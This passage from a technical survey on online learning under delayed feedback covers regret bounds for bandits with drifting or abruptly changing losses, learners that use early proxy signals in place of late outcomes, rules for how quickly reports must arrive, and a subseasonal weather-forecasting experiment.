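The same difference appears in bandit problems. For a fixed best arm and adversarial losses, Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, give the smallest possible worst-case regret as √((K + d)T), up to logarithmic factors. An adversary can force this regret separately in each of Γ + 1 equal stretches. Against a comparator that may switch arms Γ times, the total is of order

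√((K + d)(Γ + 1)T)

up to a maximum of order T. The delay part is now √(d/l) per round, where l is again the length of a stretch, compared with d/l for random rewards. With T = 8,000 and Γ = 3, and with constants and logarithms left out, the delay part of the total regret is as follows:

| Delay d | Random rewards, (Γ + 1)d | Adversarial losses, √(d(Γ + 1)T) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 1,789 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
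| 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,657 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

Both columns reach the maximum when the delay is as long as a stretch, but at short delays an adversary can do much more damage.

When the delay is constant, rotating d + 1 copies of Exp3.S gives a simple upper bound. Each copy faces at most Γ changes, so their total regret is of order √((d + 1)K(Γ + 1)T), up to a logarithmic factor. This bound multiplies the number of arms by d + 1, whereas the lower bound adds the delay to the number of arms. With four arms and a delay of 100, the formulas give about 3,600 for the upper bound and 1,800 for the lower bound. With 100 arms and the same delay, the upper bound is about seven times the lower bound. With four arms and a delay of 500, the upper bound is about 8,000, which is the most the learner could lose.

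In more recent work, Baghi measures how much the losses change during the delay, but still compares the learner with the best fixed arm. For each round, Baghi squares the largest change in any arm's loss over the past d rounds, then sums these squares over all rounds. Even a learner that sees every arm's exact loss d rounds late has regret of at least order √(dE) on some problem where this sum is at most E. If many arms drift, the lower bound is larger by up to a factor of order √(log K).

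The proof again uses coin tosses. In each block of d rounds, a toss raises or lowers one arm's loss by ε around 1/2, while another arm's loss stays at 1/2. The learner receives the old losses exactly, so noise in the reports does not contribute to the regret, but those losses reveal only old tosses. With ε = 0.05, d = 100 and T = 10,000, the arm's loss changes by at most 0.1 during the wait, so E is at most 100. The better arm in hindsight has an expected advantage of about 20.

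According to Baghi, a 2025 result by Yishay Mansour and Bar-On gives an upper bound of order √(KT + dE), up to logarithmic factors, when the reports are exact and only one arm's loss drifts. With ten arms and the values above, this is about 330. The general formula √((K + d)T) gives about 1,050, because it allows the losses to change completely during the wait. Delay thus adds little regret if the losses barely move before the reports arrive, even when an adversary controls the movement. Neither paper proves an upper bound that depends on E when the reports are noisy.

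### Bandits with a continuous range of actions

When actions form a continuous range and the learner sees only one loss value per round, estimating gradients adds so much regret that the effect of moderate delays can be negligible in comparison. In *Improved Regret for Bandit Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback*, Wan, Yao and colleagues (2024) proved a static regret bound of the form given earlier for this problem, with a delay term of √(dT), where d is the longest delay.

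Wan and colleagues' algorithm keeps its intended action fixed for a block of rounds, then makes one update from the whole block. Random errors in the gradient estimates partly cancel within a block, so delay no longer amplifies the full error of every estimate. In one dimension, with T = 10,000 rounds and a constant delay of d = 100, the delay term in their regret bound is 1,000. The corresponding term in the best earlier bound is (nd)^(1/3)T^(2/3) for a constant delay in n dimensions, or about 2,150 here. For strongly convex losses, Wan and colleagues reduced the delay term to d log T, or about 920.

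These bounds assume a fixed comparator. A bandit version of Mild-OGD handles a moving comparator using only delayed loss values. Even with fairly long delays, its dynamic regret bound is of the same order as the best known bound for bandit learners with immediate feedback. The static bound illustrates how this is possible, because in one dimension its delay term √(dT) is no larger than the delay-free term T^(3/4) as long as the delay d is at most √T, which is 100 rounds when T is 10,000.

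The effect of delay is easier to see if the learner can observe the loss at two nearby points in each round, because the difference between the two values gives a much better estimate of the slope. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* extends its method to this case for a fixed comparator. It notes that the variance of the estimate does not grow as the two points move closer together, whereas the variance of a single-value estimate grows as the sampling distance shrinks.

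For a moving comparator and immediate feedback, *Bandit Convex Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (2019) cites a 2016 bound of order √(T(1 + P)). The comparators are the minimizers of each round's loss, and the learner must know an upper limit on their path length. *Non-Stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025) proves a lower bound for two-point feedback by dividing the game into blocks, much as in the arguments above. If the delay is a constant d rounds, d + 1 copies of the 2016 algorithm can take turns, giving dynamic regret of order √((d + 1)T(1 + P)). This has the same dependence on delay and drift as the worst-case rate with full information. With T = 10,000 and P = 10, a delay of 100 rounds raises this figure from about 330 to 3,300, and there is no longer a large bandit penalty to outweigh the effect of the delay.

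## When an early signal can replace a late outcome

After an abrupt change, a learner that sees only late outcomes has to wait d rounds before it can start learning again. Many applications provide some information sooner. An online bookshop may wait weeks to find out whether a customer finished a recommended book, but it sees within seconds whether the customer downloaded it. If downloads predict well which books customers finish, the shop may be able to learn from them instead of waiting.

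### Two links instead of one

Vernade and colleagues built a bandit model around this example. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner chooses one of K actions, such as recommending a particular book.
2. It immediately sees one of S possible signals, such as "downloaded" or "ignored". Action a produces signal s with probability pₜ(s|a), which may change over time.
3. A reward between 0 and 1 arrives d rounds later. Its average value θₛ depends only on the signal s and never changes.

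The expected reward of action a in round t is therefore

Σₛ pₜ(s|a) × θₛ

Suppose customers finish 80 per cent of the books they download, and the download rate of one book falls from 50 to 20 per cent. The value of recommending it then falls from 0.40 to 0.16. A shop that knows the 80 per cent figure can calculate this from recent downloads alone.

The calculation assumes that the outcome depends on the action only through the signal, so a downloaded thriller and a downloaded textbook must be equally likely to be finished. It also assumes that the relationship between signal and outcome stays fixed while the books' popularity changes. Vernade and colleagues call the model a crude approximation of real problems.

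*Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (Mann, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea for predicting outcomes with full information. If a forecaster learns about each of N items separately, it has to wait for outcomes on every new item, and its regret can grow in proportion to d × N. If it predicts from the early signal instead, it learns how downloads relate to outcomes once for all items, and its regret grows in proportion to d + N. With 1,000 items and a delay d of 100, ignoring constants, d + N is 1,100, while d × N is 100,000.

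### Paying for the delay once

The algorithm of Vernade and colleagues, NSD-UCRL2, gives each link its own memory. In every round it does the following:

1. For each action, it calculates how often each signal appeared in the last W rounds.
2. For each signal, it averages all the rewards that have arrived so far, however old they are.
3. It allows for the uncertainty in both estimates and plays the action with the highest plausible expected reward.

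Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, its dynamic regret with Γ changes is at most

WΓ + T√(KS/W) + √(ST) + S(d + 1)

The term WΓ arises because the window contains outdated signals for W rounds after each change. The term T√(KS/W) is the regret from estimating the signal probabilities using only W rounds, and √(ST) is the regret from estimating the rewards. The delay appears only in S(d + 1), which does not contain Γ. The factor S is needed because a signal may first appear late in the game, and its first d + 1 appearances can all pass before any reward linked to it arrives.

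The best window W is of order (T/Γ)^(2/3)(KS)^(1/3), which makes the terms that depend on W add up to order T^(2/3)(ΓKS)^(1/3). The gain from signals depends on how many changes there are. With four actions, three signals, a delay of 1,000 rounds and a change every 2,000 rounds, the formula gives a regret of about 4,500 over 8,000 rounds. This is no better than the lower bound of about 4,400 for learners that ignore signals. Over 800,000 rounds, the formula gives a regret of 0.19 per round, compared with 0.54 without signals, and the delay accounts for only 0.004 of the 0.19.

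Most of the remaining regret comes from tracking the signal probabilities, which the algorithm probably does not do as well as possible. Vernade and colleagues conjecture that the best achievable regret is of order √((Γ + 1)KST) + d, which would be about 0.08 per round in the longer game. They also leave open whether having many signals makes the problem harder or only weakens their proof.

### The simulations

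Vernade and colleagues tested the algorithm with four actions and three signals, which were followed by average rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The best action produced the best signal 80 per cent of the time and had an expected reward of 0.70. The other three actions had expected rewards of 0.42, 0.34 and 0.28. Each run lasted 8,000 rounds, and after rounds 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 the actions swapped expected rewards so that the best action changed each time. The delay was 100, 500 or 1,000 rounds, and each result was an average over 50 runs.

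The window of 800 rounds was chosen in a separate test without delay. With a window of 400 rounds, the estimates were so noisy that the learner never settled on the best action. With 2,000, average regret was lower but varied much more between runs, because the window mixed data from before and after a change.

The comparison included UCB, sliding-window UCB, and several learners with extra information. NSD-UCRL2 and a Bayesian variant had lower regret than every learner without extra information at all three delays. Regret grew linearly for UCB and sliding-window UCB. At the longer delays, it also grew linearly for a UCB learner that was told when each change happened and restarted immediately. This linear growth fits the lower bound for learners that ignore signals.

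### When the model is wrong

In further tests, the model held in only some of the rounds. In the rest, the signal was random and the reward depended directly on the action. The simplest of these tests had two actions, no delay and no changes. The signals implied values of 0.70 for action 1 and 0.42 for action 2. In the unfavourable version, the direct rewards ranked the actions in the opposite order, averaging 0.1 for action 1 and 0.9 for action 2.

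When the model was wrong in 10 per cent of rounds, NSD-UCRL2 did at least as well as UCB. At 30 per cent it failed, while UCB still learned. Averaged over both kinds of round, action 1 has the higher reward at 10 per cent (0.64 against 0.47), but action 2 overtakes it at about 26 per cent and is ahead at 30 per cent (0.56 against 0.52). Action 1 still looks better from the signals, so NSD-UCRL2 keeps choosing it and loses about 0.04 per round indefinitely. Every reward arrived immediately in this test, so the learner had the data to correct this, but it didn't because it attributes rewards to signals and never compares the actions directly.

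When the direct rewards favoured action 1 instead, NSD-UCRL2 learned even at 30 per cent, though with higher regret than before. The algorithm can thus still learn with an incorrect model, as long as the model ranks the best action first.

The last test restored the three changes and used a delay of 500 rounds. The direct rewards averaged 0.9 for one of the poorer actions and 0.1 for the others. The expected rewards in the table follow from these settings.

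| Rounds in which the model is wrong | Action the signals favour | Action with high direct rewards | Result for NSD-UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.64 | 0.40 | Much lower regret than both UCB versions |
| 30 per cent | 0.52 | 0.51 | Still learns fairly quickly |
| 50 per cent | 0.40 | 0.62 | Fails, as do both UCB versions |

The signals still barely point to the best action at 30 per cent, but they point to the wrong one at 50 per cent. Ignoring the signals at 50 per cent does not help either, because the UCB learners fail under the delay and the changes.

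### Which link has to stay fixed

Esposito and colleagues asked what happens when an adversary controls one or both of the links. They measured regret against a fixed action and found that only the link from signal to outcome affects the rate. Up to logarithmic factors, the smallest possible worst-case regret is of order

- √((K + d)T) if the outcomes linked to each signal can change arbitrarily
- √((K + min{S, d})T) if they are random draws from a fixed distribution

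A learner that sees no signals has a regret rate of √((K + d)T). The proof that signals cannot improve this rate uses only two signals. One action always produces signal B, and every other action always produces signal A. The learner already knows which action it chose, so the signal adds no information and the problem is an ordinary delayed bandit.

This construction also applies when the link between signal and outcome is random but occasionally changes abruptly. When each action has its own signal, a change in the link is a change in the actions' rewards, so the lower bound for learners without signals applies. Each such change can again add about d rounds' worth of regret. A shop that tracks downloads avoids this added regret when a book's popularity changes, but still incurs it when the relationship between downloads and the later outcome changes.

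If the link between signals and losses is fixed, Esposito and colleagues' algorithm, MetaBIO, uses the signals to fill in missing outcomes. It wraps an ordinary algorithm for delayed bandits. Once the wrapper has at least d past outcomes for a signal, where d is the delay, it stops waiting when that signal appears and immediately passes on an estimate of the signal's average loss. The inner algorithm's total delay is then at most 2Sd², where S is the number of signals, regardless of the number of rounds. With three signals, a delay of 100 and 10,000 rounds, this limit is 60,000, compared with a total delay of 1,000,000 without the signals.

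Errors in the estimates add regret of order √(ST), so signals help only when there are fewer of them than rounds of delay. With four actions and the same delay and horizon, the rate is about 1,020 without signals, 265 with three signals and 735 with fifty. With a hundred or more, using the signals is no better than waiting for the outcomes. A second version of the algorithm, MetaAdaBIO, ignores the signals until the accumulated delay is large enough to justify using them.

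Simulations over 10,000 rounds showed the same pattern. With three signals and delays of 50 to 200 rounds, MetaBIO had much lower regret than the same inner algorithm without signals. Its advantage shrank as the number of signals rose from 4 to 12. With 14 signals and a delay of only 4 rounds, MetaBIO did worse than the inner algorithm without signals, and MetaAdaBIO correctly never switched to using the signals.

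### Pooling late outcomes across actions

Baghi assumes that the probabilities with which actions produce signals are fixed and known, while the average loss linked to each signal may drift. Vernade and colleagues instead allow the signal probabilities to change and keep the average loss for each signal fixed. In Baghi's setting, the early signal cannot replace the late outcome, but it can make each late outcome more informative.

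Suppose that three actions produce a certain signal with probabilities 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The learner plays them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the signal appears half the time. It plays action 1, sees the signal and later receives a loss of 1. An ordinary bandit algorithm divides the loss by the probability of the action. It charges 2 to action 1 and nothing to the others. Baghi's algorithm divides by the probability of the signal and charges each action in proportion to how likely it was to produce that signal:

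- action 1: 0.8/0.5 = 1.6
- action 2: 0.4/0.5 = 0.8
- action 3: 0/0.5 = 0

The pooled estimate assigns a loss to action 2 even though the learner did not play it. Both methods estimate each action's loss correctly on average, but the pooled estimates are less noisy. Baghi measures the noise by an effective number of actions, which is 1.44 in this example instead of 3. This number equals 1 if all the actions produce the same mix of signals, and it never exceeds the number of signals. If v is its largest possible value, regret is of order √((v − 1)T) + √(dT), up to logarithmic factors. A catalogue of thousands of books is then no harder to learn than a short one if customers respond to the books in only a few distinct ways.

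Baghi tested the method on an artificial catalogue of 200 items with six levels of customer engagement, for which v was about 2, and compared it with ordinary bandit weighting and Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm, neither of which uses signals. The table gives average regret over 20,000 rounds and eight runs.

| Delay | Ordinary weighting | Zimmert and Seldin | Pooled | Saving against each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
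| 10 | 4,577 | 2,959 | 949 | 79% and 68% |
| 50 | 4,752 | 3,557 | 1,728 | 64% and 51% |
| 200 | 5,307 | 4,735 | 3,245 | 39% and 31% |

The savings shrink as the delay grows, because pooling reduces the noise but not the delay. They also depend on tuning. When Baghi picked the best settings for Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm after seeing the results, its regret at a delay of 200 fell to 2,808, below the pooled learner's. Picking the pooled learner's settings the same way reduced its regret to 200. All the data were synthetic, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often real catalogues have this structure.

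A shop can also choose how finely to divide its signals. In another test, 16 signals belonged to four hidden groups. Regret was 1,590 when the learner treated all the signals as one, 754 when it used the four true groups and 1,080 when it kept all 16 apart. Merging signals lets the learner pool their data, but causes errors if those signals lead to different outcomes.

Baghi proved regret of order √(dE) for a learner given every action's exact loss from d rounds ago, where E measures how much the losses move during the wait. Pooling cannot remove this regret because each drifting action in the proof has its own signal, so there is nothing to pool. In Baghi's simulations of this case, with delays from 10 to 200 rounds, a learner that always played the best action according to the exact old losses did slightly worse on average than one that chose at random.

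### Early estimates that are corrected later

Real signals often fall between a perfect substitute for the outcome and a useless one. Bar-On and Mansour (2024), in *Non-stochastic Bandits With Evolving Observations*, studied learners that receive an early estimate of each loss and later revise it. With full information, their regret bound is

√(4 ln K × (T/2 + 2 × total inaccuracy))

The total inaccuracy is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest gap for any action between its estimated and true cumulative loss. If the learner has no early estimates, this sum is at most the total delay. If every estimate is within 0.1 of the true loss until the outcome arrives, the sum is at most a tenth of the total delay. A delay of 100 rounds then does no more harm than a delay of 10 without estimates. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound falls from about 4,300 to 1,370.

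Errors of the same size do less harm if they are independent and average zero, because they largely cancel when the learner adds up the estimates. A hundred errors of typical size 0.1 then leave a gap of only about 2 between the estimated and true totals, even for the worst of the ten actions, and the bound falls to about 640. If the signal always makes the same action look better than it is, the errors do not cancel, so a noisy signal can be more useful than a precise one with a consistent bias.

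All these figures assume that the true outcome eventually replaces the estimate. For bandits, Bar-On and Mansour also consider estimates whose error never falls below some ε. Their bound then has an extra term of order εT, so it no longer guarantees that average regret goes to zero.

### When the link breaks

Letting a learner maximize an early signal that correlates well with the outcome is common practice, but it can lead to the worst option. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example in which a company chooses among five marketing messages using a fast proxy for later purchases. Across individual users, the proxy and the outcome have a correlation of 0.77. But the messages with the worst outcomes artificially boost the proxy the most, so ranking the messages by proxy exactly reverses their ranking by outcome. Maximizing the proxy therefore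 selects the worst message, with results 50 per cent below those of choosing at random.

The example violates the assumption that the action affects the outcome only through the signal. A company can detect this only by comparing the average outcomes for each message after they arrive. Lee and colleagues warn that a badly chosen proxy can do harm for weeks before anyone notices, and recommend repeating the check periodically because the relationship between the proxy and the outcome can drift.

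Mann and colleagues observed a shift of this kind in real data. They trained learners to predict whether a GitHub project would have at least three updates in the next three weeks. The early signal was the number of updates in the first week. After four and a half weeks, the stream switched from mostly inactive projects to recently active ones. Learners that used the signal recovered about two and a half weeks sooner than one that waited for outcomes. However, the same first-week count corresponded to a different chance of later updates in the new group, so the learner that relied entirely on the signal had a persistent error. Another version added a correction for each project, trained on the late outcomes, and reached a lower loss.

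NSD-UCRL2 would adapt slowly to a change in the relationship between signal and outcome, because it averages all past outcomes for each signal. Suppose customers finished 80 per cent of the first 5,000 downloads and then began to finish only 40 per cent. After another 500 outcomes have arrived, the average is still 76 per cent. Using only recent outcomes would speed up the correction, but the first outcome that reflects the change would still arrive d rounds late.

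Some systems therefore use early signals without treating them as substitutes for the outcome. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for recommending podcasts at Spotify, where the outcome is a user's engagement over 60 days. The model uses each day's engagement to update its prediction of the outcome and tracks how uncertain that prediction is. The regret bound is tighter when the early data are more informative about the outcome. In a large trial on real users, the method did better than one without early data, and Spotify now uses it in production. The model learns how early and late engagement are related from complete records of older podcasts, so it still depends on outcomes that took 60 days to arrive.

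When measuring every outcome is too expensive, a learner can also combine the signal with occasional measurements. In *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, Lee and Kosorok (2026) analysed a learner that sees a signal in every round but can measure only B outcomes in T rounds. It predicts each outcome from the signal and chooses at random which outcomes to measure. When it measures one, it divides the prediction error (outcome minus prediction) by the probability of measurement and adds the result to the prediction. Suppose the model predicts 0.8 for every download, the true average is 0.6 and the learner checks one download in ten. The feedback is 0.8 for each of the nine unchecked downloads and averages 0.8 − 0.2/0.1 = −1.2 for the checked one. The overall average is (9 × 0.8 − 1.2)/10 = 0.6, which matches the true average even though the model's predictions are too high.

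With this protection, the regret bound is larger than it would be if the learner measured every outcome, by a factor of order 1 + √(T/B). This factor is 3 if the learner measures a quarter of the outcomes and 11 if it measures one in a hundred. Lee and Kosorok proved that no learner can avoid the dependence on √(T/B) in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. Their model has no delay. If the measured outcomes also arrive d rounds late, even a learner that checks all of them cannot detect that the link has broken until d rounds after it happens.

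## From regret bound to required correction speed

A regret bound limits the loss for a given delay. The inspector's employer needs the reverse calculation to decide how quickly the laboratory must report. Suppose the employer accepts an average regret of at most e × GD per round, where GD is the largest possible difference in loss between two actions in one round. For the inspector, GD is 1, so e = 0.1 allows an average loss up to 0.1 higher than the comparator's.

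The conversion is simplest in terms of the report age, d + 1. Under a constant delay, this is the age in rounds of the newest report the learner can use. Immediate feedback has a report age of 1.

### Why sublinear regret is the wrong test

If the target drifts at a constant rate, worst-case regret is linear at every delay, including zero. The usual test of whether regret is sublinear therefore cannot separate acceptable delays from unacceptable ones, but the size of the average regret can. For an inspector whose target crosses the whole range in 1,000 rounds, the coin-toss game forces an average regret of about 0.013 with immediate reports, 0.088 at a delay of 49 rounds and 0.123 at a delay of 99. An employer who tolerates an average regret of 0.1 could accept a delay of 49 rounds but not 99.

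Even sublinear regret can be of little practical use. If the path length grows like √T, the worst-case average regret falls only like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

### The worst-case rule

For steady drift over at least one crossing of the action set, the lower bound of Wan and colleagues is G√((d + 1)Dv)/(4√2) per round. Requiring this to be at most eGD and squaring both sides gives

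(d + 1)v/D ≤ 32e²

The left-hand side is the share of the action set that the target crosses during one report age. If it exceeds 32e², no algorithm can guarantee an average regret of e × GD. With e = 0.1 the limit is 0.32, so if the target crosses the set in 1,000 rounds, the report age can be at most 320 rounds.

The formula applies for e up to about 0.18, where the permitted report age reaches the crossing time D/v. For e between 0.18 and 0.35, the limit stays at the crossing time, because the unavoidable regret jumps to at least 0.35GD per round once reports are older than that. For e above 0.35, the theorem sets no limit.

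A delay that passes this test may still be too long, because the test only rules delays out. To be sure of meeting the target, the employer needs an algorithm with a guarantee. Over a long game with reports in order, Mild-OGD's bound approaches 3G√((d + 1)Dv) per round, which is small enough if

(d + 1)v/D ≤ e²/9

For e = 0.1 and the same target, this allows a report age of up to 1.1 rounds. Immediate feedback already has a report age of 1, so the guarantee leaves no room for delay. Reports that arrive out of order hardly matter, since allowing for them lowers the limit only to 1.06 rounds. The length of the game matters more, because Mild-OGD's bound includes terms that shrink slowly. Even with immediate feedback, the bound drops below 0.1 only after a little over 800,000 rounds, or about 2,200 years at one decision a day.

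The two limits differ by a factor of 288 for any small e because the permitted delay depends on the square of the regret, and the regret bounds differ by a factor of 17.

Both limits for the inspector can be tightened. If the learner knows the path length and rotates d + 1 copies of gradient descent, the guarantee approaches G√(2(d + 1)Dv) per round, and the lower limit rises to e²/2, or 5 rounds. The exact regret in the coin-toss game is about 0.4√((d + 1)v/D), which reduces the upper limit from 32e² to about 6.3e², or 63 rounds. The longest report age at which some inspector can guarantee an average regret of 0.1 therefore lies between 5 and 63 rounds, and these bounds cannot narrow that range further.

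### Rules for abrupt and steady change

If a bandit problem changes abruptly every l rounds, the lower bound of Vernade and colleagues is of order √(K/l) + d/l per round for K arms. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so GD is 1, and leaving out constants gives

d ≤ el − √(Kl)

With four arms, a change every 1,000 rounds and e = 0.1, the limit on the delay is 100 − 63 = 37 rounds. If changes come more often than every K/e² rounds (400 here), the right-hand side is negative, which means that noise alone exceeds the allowance and no delay is short enough.

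The earlier example, with one perfect arm and K − 1 useless ones, gives a rule with all its constants specified. The learner guesses blindly after each change, so its average regret exceeds e unless (d + 1)/l is at most eK/(K − 1). This limit allows a report age of 133 rounds.

For a target that moves steadily in one direction, an inspector with exact reports can copy the newest one and be off by (d + 1)v. This meets the requirement if (d + 1)v/D ≤ e, or up to 100 rounds. If the reports contain noise with standard deviation σ, the earlier estimate of the tracking error, v(1.5w + d) with a window of w = (σ/v)^(2/3), gives

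d ≤ eD/v − 1.5(σ/v)^(2/3)

With σ = 0.2 this is 100 − 51 = 49 rounds. With σ = 1 the second term is 150, so averaging reports cannot meet the requirement at any delay.

The table lists the rules. The limits are for e = 0.1, four arms, σ = 0.2, and either a crossing time of 1,000 rounds or one abrupt change per 1,000 rounds.

| Kind of change | Rule | Limit on report age | Meaning of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
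| Worst case, general theorem | (d + 1)v/D ≤ 32e² | 320 | No algorithm can guarantee e beyond it |
| Worst case, inspector's coin tosses | (d + 1)v/D ≤ 6.3e² | 63 | No algorithm can guarantee e beyond it |
| Worst case, rotation with known path length | (d + 1)v/D ≤ e²/2 | 5 | Guaranteed up to it in a long game |
| Worst case, Mild-OGD | (d + 1)v/D ≤ e²/9 | 1.1 | Guaranteed up to it in a very long game |
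| Abrupt, one perfect arm | (d + 1)/l ≤ eK/(K − 1) | 133 | No algorithm can guarantee e beyond it |
| Abrupt, noisy rewards | d/l ≤ e − √(K/l) | about 40 | Rough limit, constants left out |
| Steady, exact reports | (d + 1)v/D ≤ e | 100 | Copying the newest report is enough |
| Steady, noisy reports | d ≤ eD/v − 1.5(σ/v)^(2/3) | about 50 | Averaging recent reports is enough |
| Random direction, exact reports | √(d + 1) × v/D ≤ e | 10,000 | Typical error when copying |

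The drift rate is the same in every row that contains v, yet the limits run from 1 round to 10,000. Delay and drift rate alone do not determine how much error to expect. The employer also has to know whether the target keeps moving in one direction, how noisy the reports are, and whether the guarantee must hold against every possible sequence of losses.

Tightening the requirement by halving e to 0.05 cuts the worst-case limits to a quarter and the limit for steady drift with exact reports to a half. Under steady drift with noisy reports, the stricter requirement cannot be met, because noise and averaging already cause an error of 0.051.

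### Latency and the interval between updates

Report age is the sum of latency (the time between an action and its report) and the interval between decisions. In the standard game, that interval is one round, which accounts for the 1 in d + 1.

Suppose the factory resets the inspector's threshold only once every m days. The newest report used is d + 1 days old on the first day after a reset and d + m days old on the last day before the next, so its average age is d + (m + 1)/2 days. If reports take 10 days and resets happen every 30 days, the average age is 25.5 days. Instant reports would reduce it to 15.5 days, but daily resets with the same 10-day reports would reduce it to 11, so the infrequent resets do more harm here than the slow reports.

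In the worst case, infrequent resets have the same effect as late reports. If an adversary tosses one coin before each period of m days and keeps the target fixed throughout, the factory must choose its threshold before it has any information about that period. Its expected loss is the same as under daily resets with a delay of m − 1 days. A limit of 63 days therefore rules out quarterly resets, however fast the laboratory is.

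The length of a round has little effect on the rules. If the inspector makes two decisions a day instead of one, the latency in rounds doubles and the drift per round halves, so their product stays the same. In calendar time, the worst-case and steady-drift rules limit the drift per day times the sum of the latency and one decision interval.

### Whether a planner can know the inputs

The employer can usually work out D from the range of allowed thresholds and G from the cost of mistakes. The delay is harder to estimate. Records of past reports understate it because the slowest reports have not arrived yet.

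Delays can vary widely in software testing. A project may label a code change as defective when someone finds a defect in it, and as clean if nobody finds one within a fixed waiting time. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites a study by Cabral, Minku and colleagues in which defects took from 1 day to over 11 years to appear, with medians typically near or below 90 days. They recommended waiting 90 days as a compromise between correct labels and up-to-date ones. The project thus chooses its own delay, and if it waits less, it labels more defective changes as clean.

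The result depends heavily on which delay figure is used. With one round per day and e = 0.1, a report age of 90 days is too long under the coin-toss rule if the target crosses its range in less than about four years. For a report age of 11 years, that threshold rises to about 175 years. Bounds that use the total delay are less sensitive to a few extreme cases, but they require the employer to know the average delay, which is hard to estimate while those reports are still outstanding.

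Missing reports can also distort the data. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that an accuracy estimate based on the labels so far is only out of date if the delay is unrelated to the model and the outcome, but is biased if the model's decisions affect which labels arrive. For instance, a bank that rejects a loan application never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

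Path length is a deeper problem because it depends on a future comparator sequence. Mild-OGD can adapt to it during the game, but the employer has to set the reporting deadline before the game starts, when there is no path length yet to put into the rule.

The required delay depends on the environment and also on the comparator, which is the standard of performance that the employer chooses. If a daily coin toss sets the target at 0.4 or 0.6, as in the earlier example, a comparator that follows the daily targets moves a total distance equal to the whole range every 10 rounds on average. For e = 0.1, the general theorem would then require a report age of at most 3.2 rounds. If the comparator instead stays at 0.5, the rule sets no limit on report age over a long enough game.

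Past drift might be a guide to future drift, but it is hard to measure. Adding up the distances between successive reports does not work when the reports are noisy. With σ = 0.2, two successive reports differ by 0.23 on average, more than 200 times a true drift of 0.001. Mazzetto and Upfal call it unrealistic to assume a known limit on the drift and consider methods that need one unusable in practice. They note that others have estimated drift successfully, but only in settings with several observations from each round's distribution.

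Their own adaptive window gives some indirect information about the drift rate. In the earlier example with σ = 1 and a drift of 0.001, the window stops growing at 512 rounds. An observer who knew the noise level and assumed steady drift could infer from this a drift rate between about 0.0007 and 0.002. The permitted delay varies by a factor of nearly three across that range, and the estimate describes only past drift.

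Delay also makes drift harder to detect. Many detectors identify drift from a fall in accuracy, which they can calculate only for cases whose labels have arrived. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) notes that long delays leave these detectors with too few recent labels and make them less reliable. Someone who needs to know the drift rate to choose a delay may therefore have to shorten the delay first to estimate that rate.

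Researchers face a similar problem when they tune algorithms. The window formula for NSD-UCRL2, the bandit algorithm with early signals, depends on the horizon and the number of changes. Vernade and colleagues knew both for their simulations and calculated a window of 1,243 rounds, but still chose 800 by trial.

### Weather forecasts with feedback weeks late

*Online Learning with Optimism and Delay* (Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues, 2021) tested delayed online learning on real data by forecasting temperature and rainfall several weeks ahead in the western United States. The learner combined the forecasts of six weather models and issued its own every two weeks, 26 times a year. Forecasts for weeks 3 and 4 had a delay of two rounds, and forecasts for weeks 5 and 6 had a delay of three. The loss was the root mean squared error across 514 locations, and the tests covered 2011 to 2020.

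Their best algorithm, DORM+, gives more weight to models that would have done better than the learner's own combination. It replaces feedback that has not yet arrived with a guess, usually a copy of the latest feedback received. The table compares DORM+'s average error with that of the model with the lowest average error over the ten years.

| Forecast | Delay | Best single model | DORM+ | Difference |
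|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall, weeks 3–4 | 2 | 21.973 | 21.675 | −1.4% |
| Rainfall, weeks 5–6 | 3 | 21.993 | 21.838 | −0.7% |
| Temperature, weeks 3–4 | 2 | 2.253 | 2.247 | −0.3% |
| Temperature, weeks 5–6 | 3 | 2.270 | 2.303 | +1.5% |

In three of the four tasks, the learner did better than the best model, and for rainfall its regret was negative even against the best model of each year. The worst-case theory gives no reason to expect this. Over 26 rounds, the basic guarantee for rotating learners, GD√((d + 1)/T), is 34 per cent of GD at a delay of two rounds and 39 per cent at three. Part of the explanation is that the learner can blend models, and a blend often has a smaller error than any of the models in it, while the comparator has to use a single model all year.

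Another reason is that weather is not adversarial. In the regret bound of Flaspohler and colleagues, the regret added by delay depends on how far the learner's guess is from the sum of the missing gradients. Without a guess, that sum can grow in proportion to the delay d if the gradients all point the same way, but it grows only like √d if they are independent and average zero. A good guess reduces the added regret further, and several ways of guessing did better than making no guess in the rainfall test. *SubseasonalClimateUSA*, a related benchmark from 2021, also reports that combining forecasting methods through online learning improved accuracy.

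The experiments also tested a learner that set its caution from a worst-case upper bound on its regret. In a temperature task for 2020, it was about 48 times as cautious as a version with a tighter estimate, and it gave the six models almost equal weights. Its regret was moderately positive. The less cautious version overreacted in some years, and DORM+, which needs no such setting, did better than both.

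Rotation did worse than its guarantee suggests. In all four tasks, a single DORM+ learner had a lower error than d + 1 copies taking turns. For temperature in weeks 5 and 6, the error was 2.303 for the single learner and 2.315 for the copies. With a delay of three rounds, each of the four copies makes only six or seven forecasts a year, so it has little to learn from.

In the table, the learner's advantage is smaller at the longer delay for both rainfall and temperature. This fits the theory, but forecasting weeks 5 and 6 is a different problem from forecasting weeks 3 and 4. Flaspohler and colleagues did not vary the delay while keeping the problem the same, and they measured regret only against a fixed comparator, so their results cannot test how delay and drift combine.

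### Data streams with late labels

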